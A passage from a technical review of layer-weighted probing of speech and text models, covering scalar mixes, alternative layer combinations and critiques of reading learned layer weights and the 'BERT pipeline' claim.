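The weighted sum did worse than the last layer in six of the 40 comparisons. Four of the losses were under half a point, and the other two, both for TERA, were 1.6 points on phones and 1.1 on speakers. Since the weighted sum could have put nearly all its weight on the last layer, either training failed to find that solution or the other layers helped on the training data but not on the test data.

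Joint training brings another complication, which is that the learning rate can matter as much as the model. Yang and colleagues reported the accuracy of speaker identification with weighted sums at several settings:

| Learning rate | wav2vec 2.0 Base | HuBERT Base |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 (default) | 66.7% | 67.4% |
| 0.001 | 75.2% | 70.1% |
| 0.01 | 74.3% | 81.0% |

The two models tie at the default learning rate, but wav2vec 2.0 scores higher at 0.001 and HuBERT scores much higher at 0.01. Yang and colleagues recommend searching for a suitable learning rate for each model. They also caution that a different classifier could change the rankings.

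A weighted sum can also score worse than the best single layer. Yang and colleagues found this for both Base models on speaker identification and for every model they tested layer by layer on voice conversion, which changes a recording so that it sounds like another speaker. Using only the best layer improved HuBERT Large's distortion score from 7.22 to 7.06 and Data2vec Large's from 7.02 to 6.75 (lower is better). The researchers explain that some layers carry the original speaker's voice, which leaks into the result when those layers are included. They keep the weighted sum as the default for most tasks because it takes one training run, whereas testing every layer takes one run per layer.

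The SUPERB recipe is still in use. *Speaker-Aware Temporal Aggregation Strategies on Segment Representations for Depression Detection* (2026) applies it to six frozen speech models, on the grounds that choosing one layer in advance can bias a comparison. That is a fair reason, but a learned average still favours models whose useful layers combine well under a single matrix.

### Convolutions and separate matrices

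Shih and Harwath tested several replacements for the weighted sum. Their first comparison measured error rates when using a frozen HuBERT Base to transcribe speech in 13 languages, with either ten minutes or an hour of training data per language.

| How the layers are combined | Trained parameters | 10 minutes | 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 13 | 42.85 | 35.15 |
| Two weighted sums over separate groups of layers, joined | 1.2 million | 41.84 | 34.47 |
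| Concatenation, then projection to normal width | 7.7 million | 43.20 | 34.26 |
| Convolution across layers | 4.4 million | **41.51** | **33.88** |
| Attention across layers | 5.5 million | 48.36 | 33.92 |

Concatenation scores lower than the weighted sum with ten minutes of data but higher with an hour, as expected from the difference in parameters. The attention method, whose weights depend on the input, needs the larger dataset even more.

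The convolution combines five neighbouring layers at a time, and a stack of these steps reduces all the layers to one vector. Its coefficients can be negative, so unlike a weighted sum, it can subtract a layer from its neighbour. On phone recognition, it cut HuBERT Base's error rate from 5.41 to 3.07. That is lower than HuBERT Large's 3.53 with a weighted sum, even though HuBERT Large has more than three times as many parameters. A fair comparison uses the same method for both models, and with the convolution HuBERT Large reaches 1.76.

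Shih and Harwath checked whether the additional parameters alone explained the gain by adding about as many to the classifier behind the weighted sum. The convolution still had the lower error rate in all ten comparisons, across five speech models and two transcription tasks. But it did worse than the weighted sum at verifying speakers for four of the five models. WavLM Large's error rate on this task rose from 3.77 to 5.20, and Shih and Harwath suggest overfitting as a possible cause.

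The convolution is attractive for building a speech recogniser, but it makes a probe harder to interpret because its 4.4 million trained parameters may compute things that the frozen model did not. A control task with the same convolution would help show whether they do.

Some methods keep the name "scalar mix" but drop the shared matrix. In experiments by Vessio (2025), in *LAYA*, each layer's vector first passes through its own trained map $G_\ell$. If the maps are linear, a linear classifier on the average computes

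$$W \sum_\ell s_\ell G_\ell h_\ell = \sum_\ell (s_\ell W G_\ell)\, h_\ell$$

Each layer again has its own matrix, so the probe can subtract layers even though the weights are positive. When classifying artistic styles from a frozen image transformer, this version was right 80.8% of the time, compared with 81.7% for concatenation and 66.5% for the last layer alone. Including the intermediate layers affected accuracy far more than how they were combined.

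### Weights that depend on the input

Fixed weights are the same for every input, whether easy or hard. Several recent methods instead compute new weights for each input, $s_\ell(x)$, usually with a small attention mechanism. The results so far are mixed. One of these methods, Vessio's LAYA, reached 79.7% on the artworks, slightly below the fixed weights.

*Manifold-Constrained Residual Adaptation with Frame-Adaptive Layer Aggregation for Speaker Verification* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an unusually small version, with 2,048 parameters on WavLM Large. Speech models divide a recording into short frames. For each frame, the method normalises every layer's vector, compares it with one trained query vector, and turns the results into weights with a softmax. The task was to decide whether two recordings have the same speaker, scored by the error rate at the threshold where false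 acceptances and false rejections are equally common. Compared with fixed weights, the error rate fell from 0.85% to 0.78% on the standard English test and rose from 8.72% to 8.90% on a Chinese one. The fixed-weight figures came from earlier work, so other differences in training may account for changes this small.

Diatlova, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *VARAN*, go further and give every layer its own classifier. An attention network assigns weights to the layers for each recording, and the system combines the classifiers' log-probabilities:

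$$\log \hat{p}(y \mid x) = \sum_\ell s_\ell(x)\, \log p_\ell(y \mid x)$$

This resembles training one probe per layer and averaging their outputs, except that the weights in the average depend on the input and are trained together with the probes. A penalty keeps the weights close to a chosen distribution over the layers. It serves the same purpose as Peters and colleagues' $\lambda$, but the chosen distribution can favour the middle or top layers instead of treating all layers equally.

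Diatlova and colleagues also trained the speech models in VARAN, so its results aren't probing results. They either updated almost the whole model or used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. The word error rates below, for transcribing English speech, show how badly a weighted sum can do when the speech model is trained too.

| Model and training | Last layer | Weighted sum | VARAN |
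|---|---|---|---|
| Data2Vec Large, full training | 27.70 | 63.31 | 27.53 |
| Data2Vec Large, LoRA | 27.12 | 34.39 | 27.79 |
| WavLM Large, full training | 31.62 | 26.70 | 26.29 |
| WavLM Large, LoRA | 32.92 | 32.32 | 27.39 |

The weighted sum performed worse than the last layer in six of eight comparisons, including those with the smaller versions of both models. Diatlova and colleagues suggest that training the full model may concentrate the useful information in the last layer, which leaves little reason to combine layers. In a frozen model, the information stays in the layers where pretraining put it, so the weighted sum's advantage in SUPERB may not carry over to fine-tuned models.

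## What learned layer weights can and cannot show

A probe trained on a learned weighted average of layers produces a score and a set of layer weights. Many studies use these weights to locate information in the model, so if layer 4 gets most of the weight, they conclude that it holds most of the information about the task. Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2020), in *A Matter of Framing*, treat the weights as probabilities, so that a larger weight means the probe is more likely to use that layer. Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026), in *Shared Doubt*, continue the practice with current models, citing learned weights, together with other tests, as evidence that middle layers hold the clearest signs of whether a language model's answer is correct.

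A layer's weight depends partly on how long its vectors are, whether other layers hold the same information, and how the researchers trained the probe.

### Short vectors need large weights

The average multiplies each layer's vector by its weight, so a small weight on a long vector can have the same effect as a large weight on a short one. Let $n_\ell$ be the typical norm of the vectors in layer $\ell$, and write $h_\ell = n_\ell \hat{h}_\ell$, where $\hat{h}_\ell$ has length 1. The average is then

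$$x = \gamma \sum_\ell s_\ell\, n_\ell\, \hat{h}_\ell$$

Suppose the probe works best when the unit vectors enter in the proportions $c_\ell$. Training has to make $s_\ell n_\ell$ proportional to $c_\ell$, and the weights have to sum to one, so

$$s_\ell = \frac{c_\ell / n_\ell}{\sum_j c_j / n_j}$$

If a layer's vectors become ten times as long and nothing else changes, the layer's weight relative to every other layer falls to a tenth of what it was, although the layer holds the same information.

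In this example, a small model has three vectors per token, with norms 2, 20 and 20. The third column gives the weights that make all three vectors contribute equally, and the last column gives each layer's share of the total length when the weights are equal.

| Layer | Norm | Weight for equal contributions | Contribution with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.83 | 5% |
| 1 | 20 | 0.08 | 48% |
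| 2 | 20 | 0.08 | 48% |

Layer 0 contributes no more than the other layers even with a weight of 0.83, so that weight is not strong evidence that the task depends on layer 0. Equal weights are just as misleading, because they leave layer 0 with almost no influence.

A layer with short vectors can even get a large weight without contributing anything. If $h_0$ is close to zero, then

$$x \approx \gamma \sum_{\ell \geq 1} s_\ell h_\ell$$

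and raising $s_0$ lowers all the other weights, which shrinks the whole average. Lowering $\gamma$ would do the same. If the other layers' vectors are too long for the probe to train well, a large $s_0$ may simply act as a volume control.

### The dispute over XLNet

The best-known example is from *A Cross-Task Analysis of Text Span Representations*, in which Toshniwal, Shi and colleagues (2020) trained edge probes on the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa, SpanBERT and XLNet and compared several ways of pooling the vectors inside a span. For coreference, they plotted XLNet's layer weights for three pooling methods. With the two that scored best, the embedding layer had the largest weight, and they called this odd. Coreference normally depends on the rest of the sentence, which the embedding layer does not encode.

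Fayyaz and colleagues attribute the large weight on XLNet's embedding layer (layer 0) to differences in vector norms. They ran 500 tokens through the base versions of BERT and XLNet and measured the norms at every layer. BERT's norms stay at about the same level throughout, but XLNet's embedding vectors are far shorter than those of its other layers, so the large weight would compensate for their shortness. Compression scores for separate layers support this explanation, since layer 0 has the lowest coreference score of XLNet's 13 layers, at 2.65.

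Their criticism is a little unfair to Toshniwal and colleagues, who had remarked on the weights without concluding that XLNet relies on its embeddings. It is also indirect, because the norms come from XLNet-base and the disputed weights from XLNet-large. However, another of Toshniwal and colleagues' results supports it. When they replaced the learned weights with a plain average, XLNet's scores fell by only 0.1 points on average. If XLNet-large has the same short embedding vectors, they contribute almost nothing to a plain average, so the heavy weight on them can't have helped the scores much. (The 0.1 is an average over tasks, and coreference could differ.)

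Fayyaz and colleagues also reran the experiment after normalising each layer's vectors, and they recommend this step to anyone who interprets layer weights, especially for XLNet. They plotted the new weights in an appendix but based their conclusions on compression. Peters and colleagues sometimes normalised ELMo's layers when they introduced the method, but they did so to improve the score.

Speech models provide a clearer case. Yang and colleagues noticed that the last layer of wav2vec 2.0 Large, HuBERT Large and WavLM Large has very small values and an extremely large weight. For wav2vec 2.0 Large, they also tested layers one at a time and found nothing useful in the last one. The volume-control effect explains why a layer with nothing to contribute would get a large weight, which compensation for short vectors doesn't. Yang and colleagues infer that the weights both even out the scale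 of the layers and pick out the informative ones, though only the second function is relevant to finding where a model holds information.

Normalisation removes differences in length, but a vector's length may have little to do with the part the probe uses. Suppose the useful part has length 1 in two layers, but every vector in the second layer also includes an offset of length 10. The offset carries no information, because it is the same for every token. After the vectors are scaled to length 1, the useful part still has length 1 in the first layer but only about 0.1 in the second. The second layer now needs about ten times the weight to contribute equally, so normalisation has introduced the kind of distortion it was meant to remove. Subtracting each layer's mean vector over the dataset before scaling would avoid this particular problem.

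### Layers that hold the same information

Even with vectors of equal length, the data may not determine the weights. If two layers are identical, only their total weight affects the prediction, as with concatenated layers. Weights of 0.6 and 0, 0.3 and 0.3, or 0 and 0.6 all give the same score. If the two weights start equal, their gradients are equal and they stay equal during training, so the even split comes from their starting values.

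When layers hold the same information, splitting the weight among them also affects comparisons with other layers. Suppose a task depends equally on two pieces of information, one found only in layer 2 and the other found in identical form in layers 6 to 10. Layer 2 gets a weight of 0.5, and layers 6 to 10 get 0.1 each. A graph of the weights has a tall peak at layer 2 only because fewer layers hold the first piece.

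The residual stream makes this kind of duplication normal, because the update $u_k$ is part of the output of layer $k$ and of every later layer. Its total weight in the average is $t_k = s_k + s_{k+1} + \dots + s_L$, which, as noted earlier, never rises with depth. Subtracting neighbouring totals gives the layer weights back:

$$s_k = t_k - t_{k+1}$$

with $t_{L+1} = 0$. A layer's weight is thus the difference in strength between its own update and the next one. For a model with four layers, the numbers might be:

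| Layer | Layer weight $s_k$ | Strength of the layer's update $t_k$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (embedding) | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Layer 3 has by far the largest weight, but the updates from layers 1 and 2 contribute more to the average than its own update does. Layer 3's weight is large because the coefficient drops from 0.80 on its update to 0.20 on the last one, which means that the probe did better with the last update scaled down. Layer 1 may have computed everything the probe needs.

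The weights can also fail to identify any layer. Suppose the information a probe needs is complete at layer 2, and no later update changes the hidden state along the directions the probe uses. Then $Wh_2 = Wh_3 = \dots = Wh_L$, and every division of the weight among layers 2 to $L$ gives the same predictions. The top layer could even have a weight of 1 although the property was complete at layer 2.

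Normalising the layers before averaging them does not let a later update have more total weight than an earlier one. Dividing each vector by its length changes the total weight of the update at layer $k$ to $\sum_{\ell \geq k} s_\ell / \lVert h_\ell \rVert$, and each step up the model removes one non-negative term from this sum.

For BERT, the restriction is only approximate because the model normalises the running total after each addition. As a simplification, suppose that each layer normalises once and divides the total by 1.25. In the output of layer 12, the last update has been divided once and keeps 0.8 of its strength, while the first has been divided 12 times and keeps 0.07. A later update can therefore count for more than an earlier one. In the real model, the divisor also differs between tokens, so the same layer weights give updates different strengths for different tokens.

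### Variation across random seeds

If weight can shift between layers without affecting the predictions, the weights should vary between training runs more than the scores do. Kyriakou and colleagues provide a recent test on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, which have 32 and 36 layers. Both models answered factual questions in six languages, and GPT-4.1 judged the answers. A linear probe on a learned weighted average of the layers then predicted whether each answer was correct.

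A probe trained in one language often works in others. With Qwen3 8B and one of the two question sets, a probe trained on French had an AUROC of 0.82 on French, 0.82 on Spanish and 0.73 on Polish. The learned layer weights were less stable, varying more between random seeds than between training languages. Equal weights for all layers performed about as well as learned ones.

Redundancy would produce both results. They also mean that a researcher who trained one probe per language and compared the weights could mistake a difference between seeds for a difference between languages. Averaging the weights over several seeds smooths the curve, but the spread between seeds shows whether a peak is real.

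In the same study, the learned weights correlated with how the result changed when layers were removed (ablation). The weights also varied little between languages compared with the noise, which is consistent with a common pattern. They therefore seem to contain some information about depth, even though the probe works almost as well with equal weights.

The formula averages the raw vectors, so a layer's influence depends on the size of its vectors as well as its weight. Llama and Qwen3 normalise before each block, and Kim and colleagues found that vectors in models of this type grow with depth. With equal weights, the later layers would therefore dominate the average. Learned weights likewise understate the influence of later layers relative to earlier ones. If the weights peak in the middle, the layers' contributions probably peak somewhat later.

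### Comparing the weights with single-layer scores

On the common reading, layers with larger weights should score better when probed alone. Yang and colleagues tested this by first normalising every layer's vectors, to rule out scale as an explanation, and then training the usual weighted sum. They reported how the weights compared with single-layer scores for wav2vec 2.0 Large and HuBERT Large. Training a separate system on each layer takes a lot of compute, so they did this only for the odd-numbered layers.

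They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are the same, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one reverses the other.

| Task | Rank correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising speech sounds | 0.393 | 0.031 |
| Identifying the speaker | 0.494 | 0.007 |
| Recognising emotion | 0.371 | 0.041 |
| Converting one voice into another | −0.693 | below 0.001 |
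| Removing background noise | 0.711 | below 0.001 |

Only noise removal shows a strong positive relation between a layer's weight and its score. In the first three tasks, one ranking accounts for 14% to 24% of the variance in the other, so a layer's weight is a poor guide to its score. For speaker identification, the layer with the largest weight was not the best-scoring layer in either model. The weights also jumped up and down between neighbouring layers, while the single-layer scores changed smoothly. Normalisation did not affect the weighted sum's scores, so the mismatch doesn't come from a probe that failed to train.

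The negative correlation for voice conversion may come from a difference between training and testing. Yang and colleagues trained each system on 60 recordings of the target speaker, so the input and output voices were the same. In the tests, the input came from a different speaker. A layer that carries the speaker's voice therefore helps in training, but in testing it brings the wrong voice into the output. Training would therefore favour the layers that do worst in the tests. De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020) warn more generally in *What's so special about BERT's layers?* that layer weights reflect only the training data and may misstate a layer's importance for new data.

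The test covers only two speech models and leaves out half the layers. Yang and colleagues do not state how many points each correlation uses. If they pooled the two models, any overall difference between the models also affects the correlations. If they treated neighbouring layers as independent, the p-values are too low, because those layers hold much the same information.

A low correlation also doesn't prove that the weights are meaningless, because a layer's weight can depend on what it adds to the other layers, while its single-layer score measures how well it does alone. For example, layers A and B might each be right 90% of the time and make the same mistakes, while layer C is right only 70% of the time but corrects many of those mistakes. A probe that combines the layers should give C a substantial weight, although C ranks last on its own. The study does show that researchers cannot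 use the weights in place of probing each layer, and Yang and colleagues recommend single-layer tests to judge a layer's quality.

### Nearly equal weights

Sometimes the weights hardly differ. Acs, Hamerlik and colleagues (2023), in *Morphosyntactic Probing of Multilingual BERT Models*, built 247 probing tasks in 42 languages. Each task is to predict one grammatical feature of one class of word, such as the tense of English verbs or the case of Hungarian nouns. They probed multilingual BERT (mBERT) and XLM-R by training a small network on a learned weighted average of 13 vectors, one from the embedding layer and one from each of the 12 transformer layers.

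Across all the tasks, the largest weight was at most 2.22 times the smallest for mBERT and 2.24 times for XLM-R. Acs and colleagues also computed the entropy of the weights, $-\sum_\ell s_\ell \log_2 s_\ell$, which is highest, at 3.70 bits, when all 13 weights are equal. The lowest entropy in any task was 3.62 bits, equivalent to about 12.3 equal weights.

Layers with almost equal learned weights can still differ in how well a probe recovers grammatical information from them. For mBERT, average accuracy was about 80% with the embedding layer alone and 90.4% with the weighted average of all layers. Accuracy rose gradually with depth, and the upper layers alone did about as well as the weighted average. The lowest and highest layers therefore differed by about ten points despite their almost equal weights, which are commonly read as a sign that grammatical information is spread almost evenly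 over the model.

The training settings may explain why the weights stayed so close together. Acs and colleagues used 2,000 training sentences in batches of 128, which makes 16 steps per pass through the data, and training stopped after 22 passes on average, or about 350 steps. They used the Adam algorithm with a learning rate of 0.001. Adam typically changes a parameter by about the learning rate per step if the gradient keeps pointing the same way, and by less otherwise. In 350 steps, the number $a_\ell$ behind a layer weight can therefore move by about 0.35. If all these numbers start equal, one moves up as far as it can and another moves down, the ratio of the two weights is

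$$\frac{e^{0.35}}{e^{-0.35}} = e^{0.70} \approx 2.0$$

The largest observed ratio, 2.24, would take about 400 steps to reach. The weights could therefore be nearly equal because training was too short, even if the best weights were far from equal. Acs and colleagues did not test this explanation, but training for longer or with a higher learning rate would show whether it is correct.

In *What Does BERT Learn About Prosody?*, Kakouros and O'Mahony (2023) set the learning rate to 0.01 for the layer weights and 0.00005 for the classifier, so that the weights could adjust faster. At a rate of 0.01, it takes only about 35 steps for one weight to become twice as large as another. One study can therefore find nearly equal weights and another sharply peaked ones partly because they used different learning rates. The penalty that Peters and colleagues added to keep ELMo's weights close to equal can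 also cause such a difference.

The small differences that remain may still be informative. Acs and colleagues found that the upper layers had the larger weights in each of the 50 tasks with the highest ratios. They point out that this conflicts with the view that BERT handles simple grammatical features in its lower layers, but it agrees with their single-layer results. Tasks with less even weights in mBERT also tended to have less even weights in XLM-R, with a rank correlation of 0.63 between the entropies of the weights.

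### Different labels for the same text

The weights also depend on how annotators define the task. Kuznetsov and Gurevych studied semantic roles. In "Mary was given a book by John", John is the giver whether or not his name comes first. Linguists have several schemes, or formalisms, for labelling such roles:

- **PropBank** uses a few numbered roles and stays close to syntax.
- **VerbNet** has about 30 roles with general names, such as Agent and Instrument.
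- **FrameNet** groups words by the situation they describe and gives each situation its own roles, such as Buyer and Seller.

Kuznetsov and Gurevych trained linear probes on mBERT and learned separate layer weights for the verb and for the word that fills the role. Their English data had all three kinds of label on the same sentences, so any differences in the results could not come from the text.

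For the word that fills the role, the weights were similar under PropBank, VerbNet and FrameNet, and resembled those of a probe for grammatical relations. For the verb, the weights again favoured the layers used for grammatical relations with PropBank labels, but VerbNet and FrameNet labels moved them to the lower layers that probes use to identify the word itself. This makes sense because VerbNet and FrameNet assign roles according to the group a verb belongs to, so identifying the verb helps the probe. A single set of weights for both words would have blended these patterns.

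A claim that BERT represents semantic roles at a certain depth is therefore incomplete without the labelling scheme. Even naming the scheme may not be enough, because in German the weights for PropBank verbs resembled those for VerbNet and FrameNet. Kuznetsov and Gurevych trace this to the history of the German labels. Annotators first made them for FrameNet, and others later converted them to the PropBank style. The numbered roles are consistent within a group of related verbs, so identifying the group helps the probe predict the role.

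The explanation is plausible, but the schemes also differ in their number of labels. The English probes used 5 labels for PropBank, 23 for VerbNet and 189 for FrameNet, and a task with more labels may need more information about individual words, whatever theory the labels are based on. The German comparison is also weaker evidence about the model because its PropBank probe was right 71% of the time, compared with 96% in English. The German data had 5,500 labelled roles, compared with 23,900 in English.

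### What the weights can support

Layer weights are most useful as a description of what one probe used when it had all the layers available. A test of one layer at a time cannot provide this. Kakouros and O'Mahony ran both kinds of test on BERT-base, using three sets of transcribed speech. The probes predicted which words the speaker had stressed and the part of speech of each word. These are the accuracies:

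| Dataset | Stress, best layer | Stress, weighted average | Part of speech, best layer | Part of speech, weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio news | 85.3% | 87.1% | 94.3% | 96.0% |
| Conversations | 76.1% | 78.1% | 94.7% | 97.9% |
| Audiobooks | 81.1% | 82.7% | 90.1% | 98.5% |

The weighted average beat the best single layer in all six comparisons, which suggests that the layers complement one another. The 8.4-point gain for parts of speech in audiobooks is so large that differences in how the two kinds of probe were trained may have contributed to it.

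The weights followed similar patterns in the three datasets. For stress, they were spread mainly over layers 2 to 8, peaking at layer 3. For parts of speech, they were concentrated in layers 0 to 4. Kakouros and O'Mahony averaged the weights over five runs, so a single unusual seed is unlikely to explain the patterns. De Vries and colleagues also found consistent weight curves across datasets for the same task, and Toshniwal and colleagues found fairly consistent weights across different ways of pooling a span.

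Repetition rules out some kinds of chance, but it doesn't rule out the effect of norm. A model whose embedding vectors are short has short embedding vectors in every dataset, so the same distortion will recur each time. Comparing two tasks on the same model is safer. If tasks $A$ and $B$ use the same vectors, the earlier formula for the weights gives

$$\frac{s_\ell^A}{s_\ell^B} = K\, \frac{c_\ell^A}{c_\ell^B}$$

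where $K$ is the same for every layer. The norm $n_\ell$ has cancelled out. If layer 2 has three times as much weight for parts of speech as for stress, and layer 7 has a third as much, the difference reflects the tasks and not the length of the vectors. The argument assumes that training has found the best weights for both tasks, and it doesn't work for two different models, because their norms differ.

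The study of stress meets the main condition because it uses the same sentences and the same frozen model for both sets of labels. BERT's norms therefore can't explain why the weights for stress extend further up the model than those for parts of speech. The single-layer scores are consistent with the weights, since accuracy fell by 7 to 13 points for parts of speech but only 2 to 4 points for stress between the best layer and the last one tested.

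## Adding layers step by step and the claim of a pipeline in BERT

Layer weights show which layers a trained probe uses, but not how many layers a sentence must pass through before a probe can read a label. Tenney and colleagues tried to measure this in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* by training a series of probes, each given one more layer than the last. They concluded that BERT processes a sentence in roughly the same order as older language software, which tagged parts of speech, then analysed syntax, then worked out who did what to whom, and then decided which words refer to the same thing. This conclusion became widely accepted, and later researchers have tested it in several ways.

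### Centre of gravity and expected layer

The claim rests on two measures, which both use the learned weighted average. For the centre of gravity, one probe receives all the layers, and its layer weights $s_\ell$ are used to average the layer numbers:

$$\text{centre of gravity} = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \ell\, s_\ell$$

The centre of gravity is an average, so different sets of layer weights can produce the same value. In a model with an embedding layer and four transformer layers, it is 2 if each of the five vectors has a weight of 0.2, if layer 2 has all the weight, or if layers 0 and 4 have 0.5 each. Tenney and colleagues therefore also measured how far the weights departed from uniform.

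Cumulative scoring does without the weights. The probe $P^{(0)}$ receives layer 0, $P^{(1)}$ receives a learned weighted average of layers 0 and 1, and so on up to $P^{(L)}$, which receives every layer. The gain from layer $\ell$ is

$$\Delta^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{Score}(P^{(\ell)}) - \mathrm{Score}(P^{(\ell-1)})$$

and the expected layer is the average layer number, weighted by these gains:

$$\text{expected layer} = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell\, \Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta^{(\ell)}}$$

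Each probe keeps access to the lower layers, so its score doesn't drop when a later layer discards information. If every example became readable at a particular layer and stayed readable, the expected layer would be the average of those layers, excluding examples already readable at layer 0.

Suppose the scores at layers 0 to 3 are 80, 88, 90 and 91. The gains are 8, 2 and 1, and the expected layer is

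$$\frac{1 \times 8 + 2 \times 2 + 3 \times 1}{8 + 2 + 1} = \frac{15}{11} \approx 1.36$$

If the last probe scores 89 instead, its gain is −1 and the expected layer falls to $(8 + 4 - 3)/9 = 1.0$, although nothing has changed at layers 1 and 2. With a last score of 82, the formula gives −6, which doesn't correspond to any layer.

The last score has this much influence because it enters every term. Writing $S_\ell$ for the score of $P^{(\ell)}$, the formula can be rearranged as

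$$\text{expected layer} = \frac{\sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1} (S_L - S_\ell)}{S_L - S_0}$$

Suppose a task in a 24-layer model has a total gain of 10 points and an expected layer of 6.0. If only the last probe scores half a point lower, the expected layer drops to 5.05. A one-layer difference between two tasks can therefore come from one unlucky training run.

### Different depths for the same task

These are the results for the 24-layer BERT-large:

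| Task | Expected layer | Centre of gravity |
|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 3.4 | 11.7 |
| Constituent labelling | 3.8 | 13.1 |
| Dependency labelling | 5.7 | 13.8 |
| Entity labelling | 4.6 | 13.2 |
| Semantic role labelling | 6.5 | 13.6 |
| Coreference | 9.5 | 15.8 |
| Proto-roles | 9.9 | 12.7 |
| Relation classification | 9.4 | 12.8 |

Tenney and colleagues describe an order for five of the tasks: parts of speech, constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. The expected layers follow this order exactly, and the centres of gravity nearly follow it, with dependencies and semantic roles having about the same value.

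However, the two measures give different depths, with the gains concentrated in layers 1 to 7 and the weights in layers 9 to 20. Part-of-speech tagging, for example, falls near layer 3 when measured by gains and near layer 12 when measured by weights. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to examples that a probe can guess from shallow clues, and say that harder examples need later layers. They also observed that the largest weights tend to fall on or just after the last layers that still improve the score.

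Norm and redundancy also distort the weights. Because the residual stream carries information forward, a probe with most of its weight on layer 12 may still rely on what layer 3 added. Uniform weights on BERT-large's 25 vectors would give a centre of gravity of 12.0, so the values of 12.7 and 12.8 for proto-roles and relations don't show that these tasks belong in the middle of the model. Tenney and colleagues reported that the weights for both tasks are close to uniform.

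The order is also an average over many sentences. Tenney and colleagues applied the series of probes to single examples and found some where the order was reversed. In a sentence about a baseball player who "smoked Toronto", the early probes label "Toronto" as a place. At higher layers, the probes for semantic roles identify it as the thing being smoked, and only then does the entity label change to an organisation, the team. The semantic role is settled before the entity type here, although entities have the lower expected layer. Older pipeline software usually could not go back and correct an earlier stage in this way.

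### The reanalysis by Niu, Lu and Penn

The original comparison relied on inspecting the numbers by eye. Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, instead numbered the eight tasks in pipeline order and correlated that order with each measure. The correlation was weak for the centre of gravity ($r = 0.319$, $p = 0.44$) and very strong for the expected layer ($r = 0.933$, $p = 0.0005$).

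Eight tasks are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. The usual approximation gives a 95% interval of −0.50 to 0.84 for the weak correlation and 0.67 to 0.99 for the strong one, so the weak correlation is compatible with either no relation or a close one. The result also depends on where proto-roles and relations are placed. They come last in the order of eight, but their near-uniform weights pull their centres of gravity towards the middle layers. With only the five tasks that the original claim ordered, the centres of gravity in the table above correlate with the order at 0.94. Five points can line up by chance, but the weak correlation across eight tasks does little to refute the original claim.

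Niu and colleagues have two deeper objections. One is that layer numbers are only ordinal. The step from layer 1 to layer 2 may differ in size from the step from layer 20 to layer 21, so averaging the numbers may be meaningless.

This matters when two tasks' gains are spread differently across the layers. Suppose one task makes all its gain at layer 5, while another makes 60% at layer 1 and 40% at layer 12. Their expected layers are 5.0 and 5.4, so the second task appears to come later, even though it has made most of its gain by layer 1. If one task had reached a smaller share of its final gain than the other at every layer, any renumbering that kept the layers in order would preserve the ranking.

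To avoid the average, Niu and colleagues also ranked each task's gains from largest to smallest and computed Kendall's $\tau$, a rank correlation, between those ranks and the layer numbers. A high value means that the large gains come early. $\tau$ was 0.66 for parts of speech and 0.26 for relations. Although the ordinal objection is correct in principle, $\tau$ still followed the pipeline order closely across the eight tasks ($r = -0.793$, $p = 0.02$).

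Niu and colleagues' other, more damaging objection is that a task can have a high expected layer just because its gains are spread out. The gains for the three most semantic tasks (coreference, proto-roles and relations) are spread over much of the model, so these tasks are not localised. Every task has its largest gain in the first four layers, and six of the eight have it in layer 1. Since gains can't begin below layer 1, spreading them out can only raise the expected layer. A task with equal gains at all 24 layers would have an expected layer of 12.5, but this wouldn't mean that it came later in a pipeline than any other task. Niu and colleagues found that the evenness of the gains follows the pipeline order almost as closely as the expected layer does ($r = -0.869$).

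They conclude that the data fit equally well with a description in which surface, syntactic and semantic information run in parallel through all the layers, with the semantic information spread more evenly. The early peaks are strong evidence against a strict pipeline, in which coreference would gain little until the syntax was finished, but weaker evidence against the more modest claim that semantic tasks keep improving over more layers. Tenney and colleagues had already noted that semantic information is more spread out, so the two sides disagree less about the data than about whether "pipeline" describes them fairly.

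### Surface, syntax and meaning in sentence vectors

The other main source of the pipeline view is *What Does BERT Learn about the Structure of Language?* by Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019). They probed each layer of BERT-base separately, using ten tasks about whole sentences, and concluded that surface information is at the bottom, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top. Niu and colleagues list the best layer for each task:

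| Group | Task | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | Sentence length | 3 |
| Surface | Which word from a list occurs | 4 |
| Syntactic | Depth of the syntax tree | 6 |
| Syntactic | Top-level constituents | 7 |
| Syntactic | Whether two neighbouring words were swapped | 9 |
| Semantic | Tense | 9 |
| Semantic | Number of the subject | 6 |
| Semantic | Number of the object | 7 |
| Semantic | Whether a word was replaced by an odd one | 12 |
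| Semantic | Whether two joined clauses were swapped | 9 |

Kendall's $\tau$ between a task's group (surface, syntactic or semantic) and its best layer is 0.596, but it drops to 0.269 without the two surface tasks. The surface tasks clearly peak at lower layers, but four of the five semantic tasks peak at layers 6 to 9, the same range as the syntactic ones. The peaks are also shallow. For tense, accuracy at layers 6 and 11 differs by only 0.3 points.

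The labels "syntactic" and "semantic" are questionable. A reviewer objected that tense, subject number and object number are arguably grammatical, and Niu and colleagues agreed but kept the original groups. Moving those three tasks to the syntactic group raises $\tau$ for the eight non-surface tasks from 0.27 to 0.60, because the two remaining semantic tasks peak at layers 9 and 12. Two tasks are too few to establish where semantics belongs, but a result that changes this much when three tasks are relabeled is also weak evidence against a separation.

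### GridLoc

Niu and colleagues then built a probe of their own, GridLoc. A single set of layer weights for a whole dataset can't show whether different sentences draw on different layers, or which tokens hold the information. GridLoc works in four steps:

1. At each layer, a small recurrent network reads the vectors of all the tokens and gives each token an attention weight. The weights at a layer sum to one.
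2. The probe averages the token vectors with these weights, which leaves one vector per layer.
3. A second attention step gives each layer a weight for this particular sentence and averages the layers.
4. A small classifier predicts the label from the result.

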